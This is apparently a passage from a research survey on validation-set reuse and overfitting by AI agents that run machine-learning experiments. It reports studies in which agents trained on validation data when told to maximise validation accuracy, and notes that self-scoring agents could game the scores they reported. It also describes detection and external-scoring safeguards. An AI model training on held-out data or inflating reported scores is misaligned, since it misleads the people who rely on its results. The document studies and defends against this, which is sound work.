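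The bound is also weak for prompts of this length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt. That much overfitting is possible in principle, because a 32-token prompt can hold about 530 bits, which by the formula for label information is enough to get up to about 69 per cent of 5,000 coin-flip labels right. The true risk is probably much smaller, since real prompts contain ordinary machine-learning choices rather than encoded labels. Bertran and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by giving likely prompts more weight, but they leave open how to do this for prompts that agents write.

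### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model it submitted had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also publishes a rounded score.

Here the bound is much more useful, because there are few possible records of feedback. Suppose the explorer may submit 50 models and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in

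C(49, 6) ≈ 14 million

ways. For 5,000 validation examples and 95 per cent confidence across all seven checkpoints, the margin is 4.7 points at the seventh improvement and 2.4 at the first. If the explorer saw exact accuracies instead, there would be 5,001⁴⁹ possible sequences of scores before the fiftieth submission, and the same counting argument would give a margin of about 20 points.

On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than those with full scores on examples that no agent had seen. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, with effects large enough for "better" or "not better" to guide the search.

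For the five classification tasks, they also calculated intervals with a sharper inequality for right-or-wrong losses, which gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The gaps between validation accuracy and accuracy on the unseen examples were at most 1.9 points, and all lay within the margins. Some intervals for later models didn't overlap those for earlier ones, so the improvement there was not just luck on the validation set.

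These guarantees assume that the agent gets information about the validation labels only through the permitted feedback. Some of these public datasets might have been in Claude's training data. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this mattered much. The agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and very short prompts failed. They accept that only a test on data collected after the model's training could rule it out.

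### Agents that could see the validation examples

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy and gave them the labelled validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added label noise.

Some agents fine-tuned their models on the validation data, others mixed it into the training set, and a few trained on it alone in a second phase. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than the result on unseen examples.

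Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. Treating a failed reproduction as a warning of overfitting would therefore have caught every serious case, with a false alarm rate of 9 per cent.

This is a strong result for a crude kind of overfitting, in which the agents memorised labels directly, as a lookup table would. "Train on the validation set" is a very short description, and it fails only because the reproducer has no validation set to train on. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect an agent that had gained two points by choosing the luckiest of hundreds of scores, and with a 5 per cent threshold it might well miss one.

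### False improvements in a long search

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this subtler kind. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. The search used a fixed evaluation set to choose which change to accept, if any. Another 50,000 examples, kept out of the search, showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. They repeated the search 30 times with each of two evaluation set sizes.

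The simplest rule accepts the change with the largest gain on the evaluation set. With 2,000 evaluation examples, 75 of the roughly 390 changes it accepted (about 19 per cent) brought no real improvement. For the worst rule tested, the share was 20.7 per cent.

Yet the final scores were only slightly inflated. Under the simplest rule, the evaluation set overstated the total improvement by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 points with 10,000. The bound for 1,600 predictors fixed in advance allows 4.5 and 2.0 points. The bad changes also did little lasting damage, since the program still improved by about 7 points. Such errors are tolerable for someone who only wants a better program, but not for someone who wants to know which changes helped, because about one in five of them didn't.

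Requiring statistical evidence removes most of the false improvements. With an ordinary paired significance test at the 5 per cent level, only four of about 190 accepted changes were false at the smaller size. That test has no guarantee over a long search, so Sun and colleagues designed a stricter method called REUSE. It tells the search only which change won, if any, and sets the threshold for each test to allow for every possible history of earlier decisions.

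After 99 rounds with three accepted changes, there are about 80 million possible histories. With that many, if two versions of the program disagree on 10 per cent of cases, the formula requires a true improvement of about 6 points for reliable detection with 2,000 examples, or 2.7 points with 10,000. In the experiments, REUSE accepted no false improvements and still reached about the same final performance as the simplest rule. It accepted only about three changes per search with the smaller set, so it must have reached that performance there through a few large improvements.

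### When agents grade their own work

The gaps are larger on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents enter past Kaggle competitions. An agent typically produces many candidate solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025), cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing by test score instead raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

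Part of that 9 to 13 point gap would remain even if nobody had overfitted the validation data, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test set.

The rest has several possible causes. In the earlier systems that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe, agents reported their own validation scores, so a bug could make a score far too high. Agents could also game the scores they reported, and different candidates could use different random splits. Different splits make comparisons noisier. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of cases and differ on 5 per cent, the difference between their scores on a shared set of 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points. If each is scored on its own 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 1.3 points, because the mistakes that similar models share no longer cancel out.

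Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed the procedure in their own agent, AIRA2, so that a separate program scores every candidate on the same examples, whose labels the agent can't see. The candidate to submit is chosen using a further set of examples. The agent then kept improving with more time, ranking above 81.5 per cent of competition entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1 per cent after 72. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, had caused the "overfitting" in earlier work.

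Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that when an agent made independent attempts, choosing by its own validation score gave a result 6.8 percentile points below the best attempt by test score. With one long session, the gap was only 1.9 points, presumably because the agent kept using the same validation code. The next table compares versions of the long session on 14 competitions.

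| Set-up | Medal rate, chosen by validation score | Medal rate, chosen by test score |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One session with helper agents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

These rates come from only 14 competitions, so they are uncertain by 7 points or more in each direction. But the 20-point gap in the last row is hard to explain by test-set luck alone, because three parallel sessions without messages had a gap of 8 points. The agents had found solutions good enough for a medal but submitted others.

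### A validation set of nine models

In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace a benchmark of 295 computer tasks with a small subset on which AI models would get nearly the same scores. To test a way of choosing the subset, they left out one model, chose the tasks using the others, and compared the left-out model's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark. They also ran an automated search for better ways of choosing, but its validation gains didn't carry over to a held-out model.

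Their other results show how noisy such a comparison can be. With their final method, the average error over nine left-out models was 2.2 points for a subset of 50 tasks, but 4.4 points for 49 and 4.2 for 51. Adding or removing one task shouldn't change the error that much. Although there were 295 tasks, only the nine models counted as examples for predicting a new model's score. A search that tries many methods on nine examples can easily find one that suits those nine.

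### What separates mild cases from serious ones

Much of the difference between the mild and serious cases comes from the number of independent validation examples. In the forest-cover search, using five times as many examples reduced the inflation from 0.43 to 0.15 points, close to the 0.19 that the square-root rule predicts. The serious cases include validation sets of 40 tissue samples and nine models. A large validation set isn't enough if its examples are related, as when several records come from one patient.

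An agent that can see the individual validation examples can train on them, so more validation data give it more to memorise, whereas an agent that sees only scores has to infer the labels slowly and makes little attempt to do so in an ordinary search. For three of the tasks in the stress test, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation set at full size and added no label noise, and the agents still trained on the validation examples.

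How much reused validation data mislead depends more on the variety of the candidates than on their number. Tripling the number of settings made little difference on MNIST-1D, probably because models of the same design make mostly the same mistakes. When an agent makes independent attempts, each with its own program and its own way of measuring success, the best score can owe much more to luck.

The harm from reuse also depends on who computes the score. In the experiments where reuse did little harm, software outside the agent's control scored every candidate on the same examples. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, also uses shared software to run every validation. The software picks the program with the best validation result and tests it once on data that the agent never sees. When agents score themselves, a high score can come from a bug or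 an easy split, and choosing the highest score favours candidates with those flaws.

The experiments don't show how much each factor contributes. The stress test changed the prompt and the access together, and sometimes the size and the noise too. AIRA2 differed from earlier agents in much more than its scoring. Only the forest-cover search varied the size of the evaluation set and kept everything else fixed.
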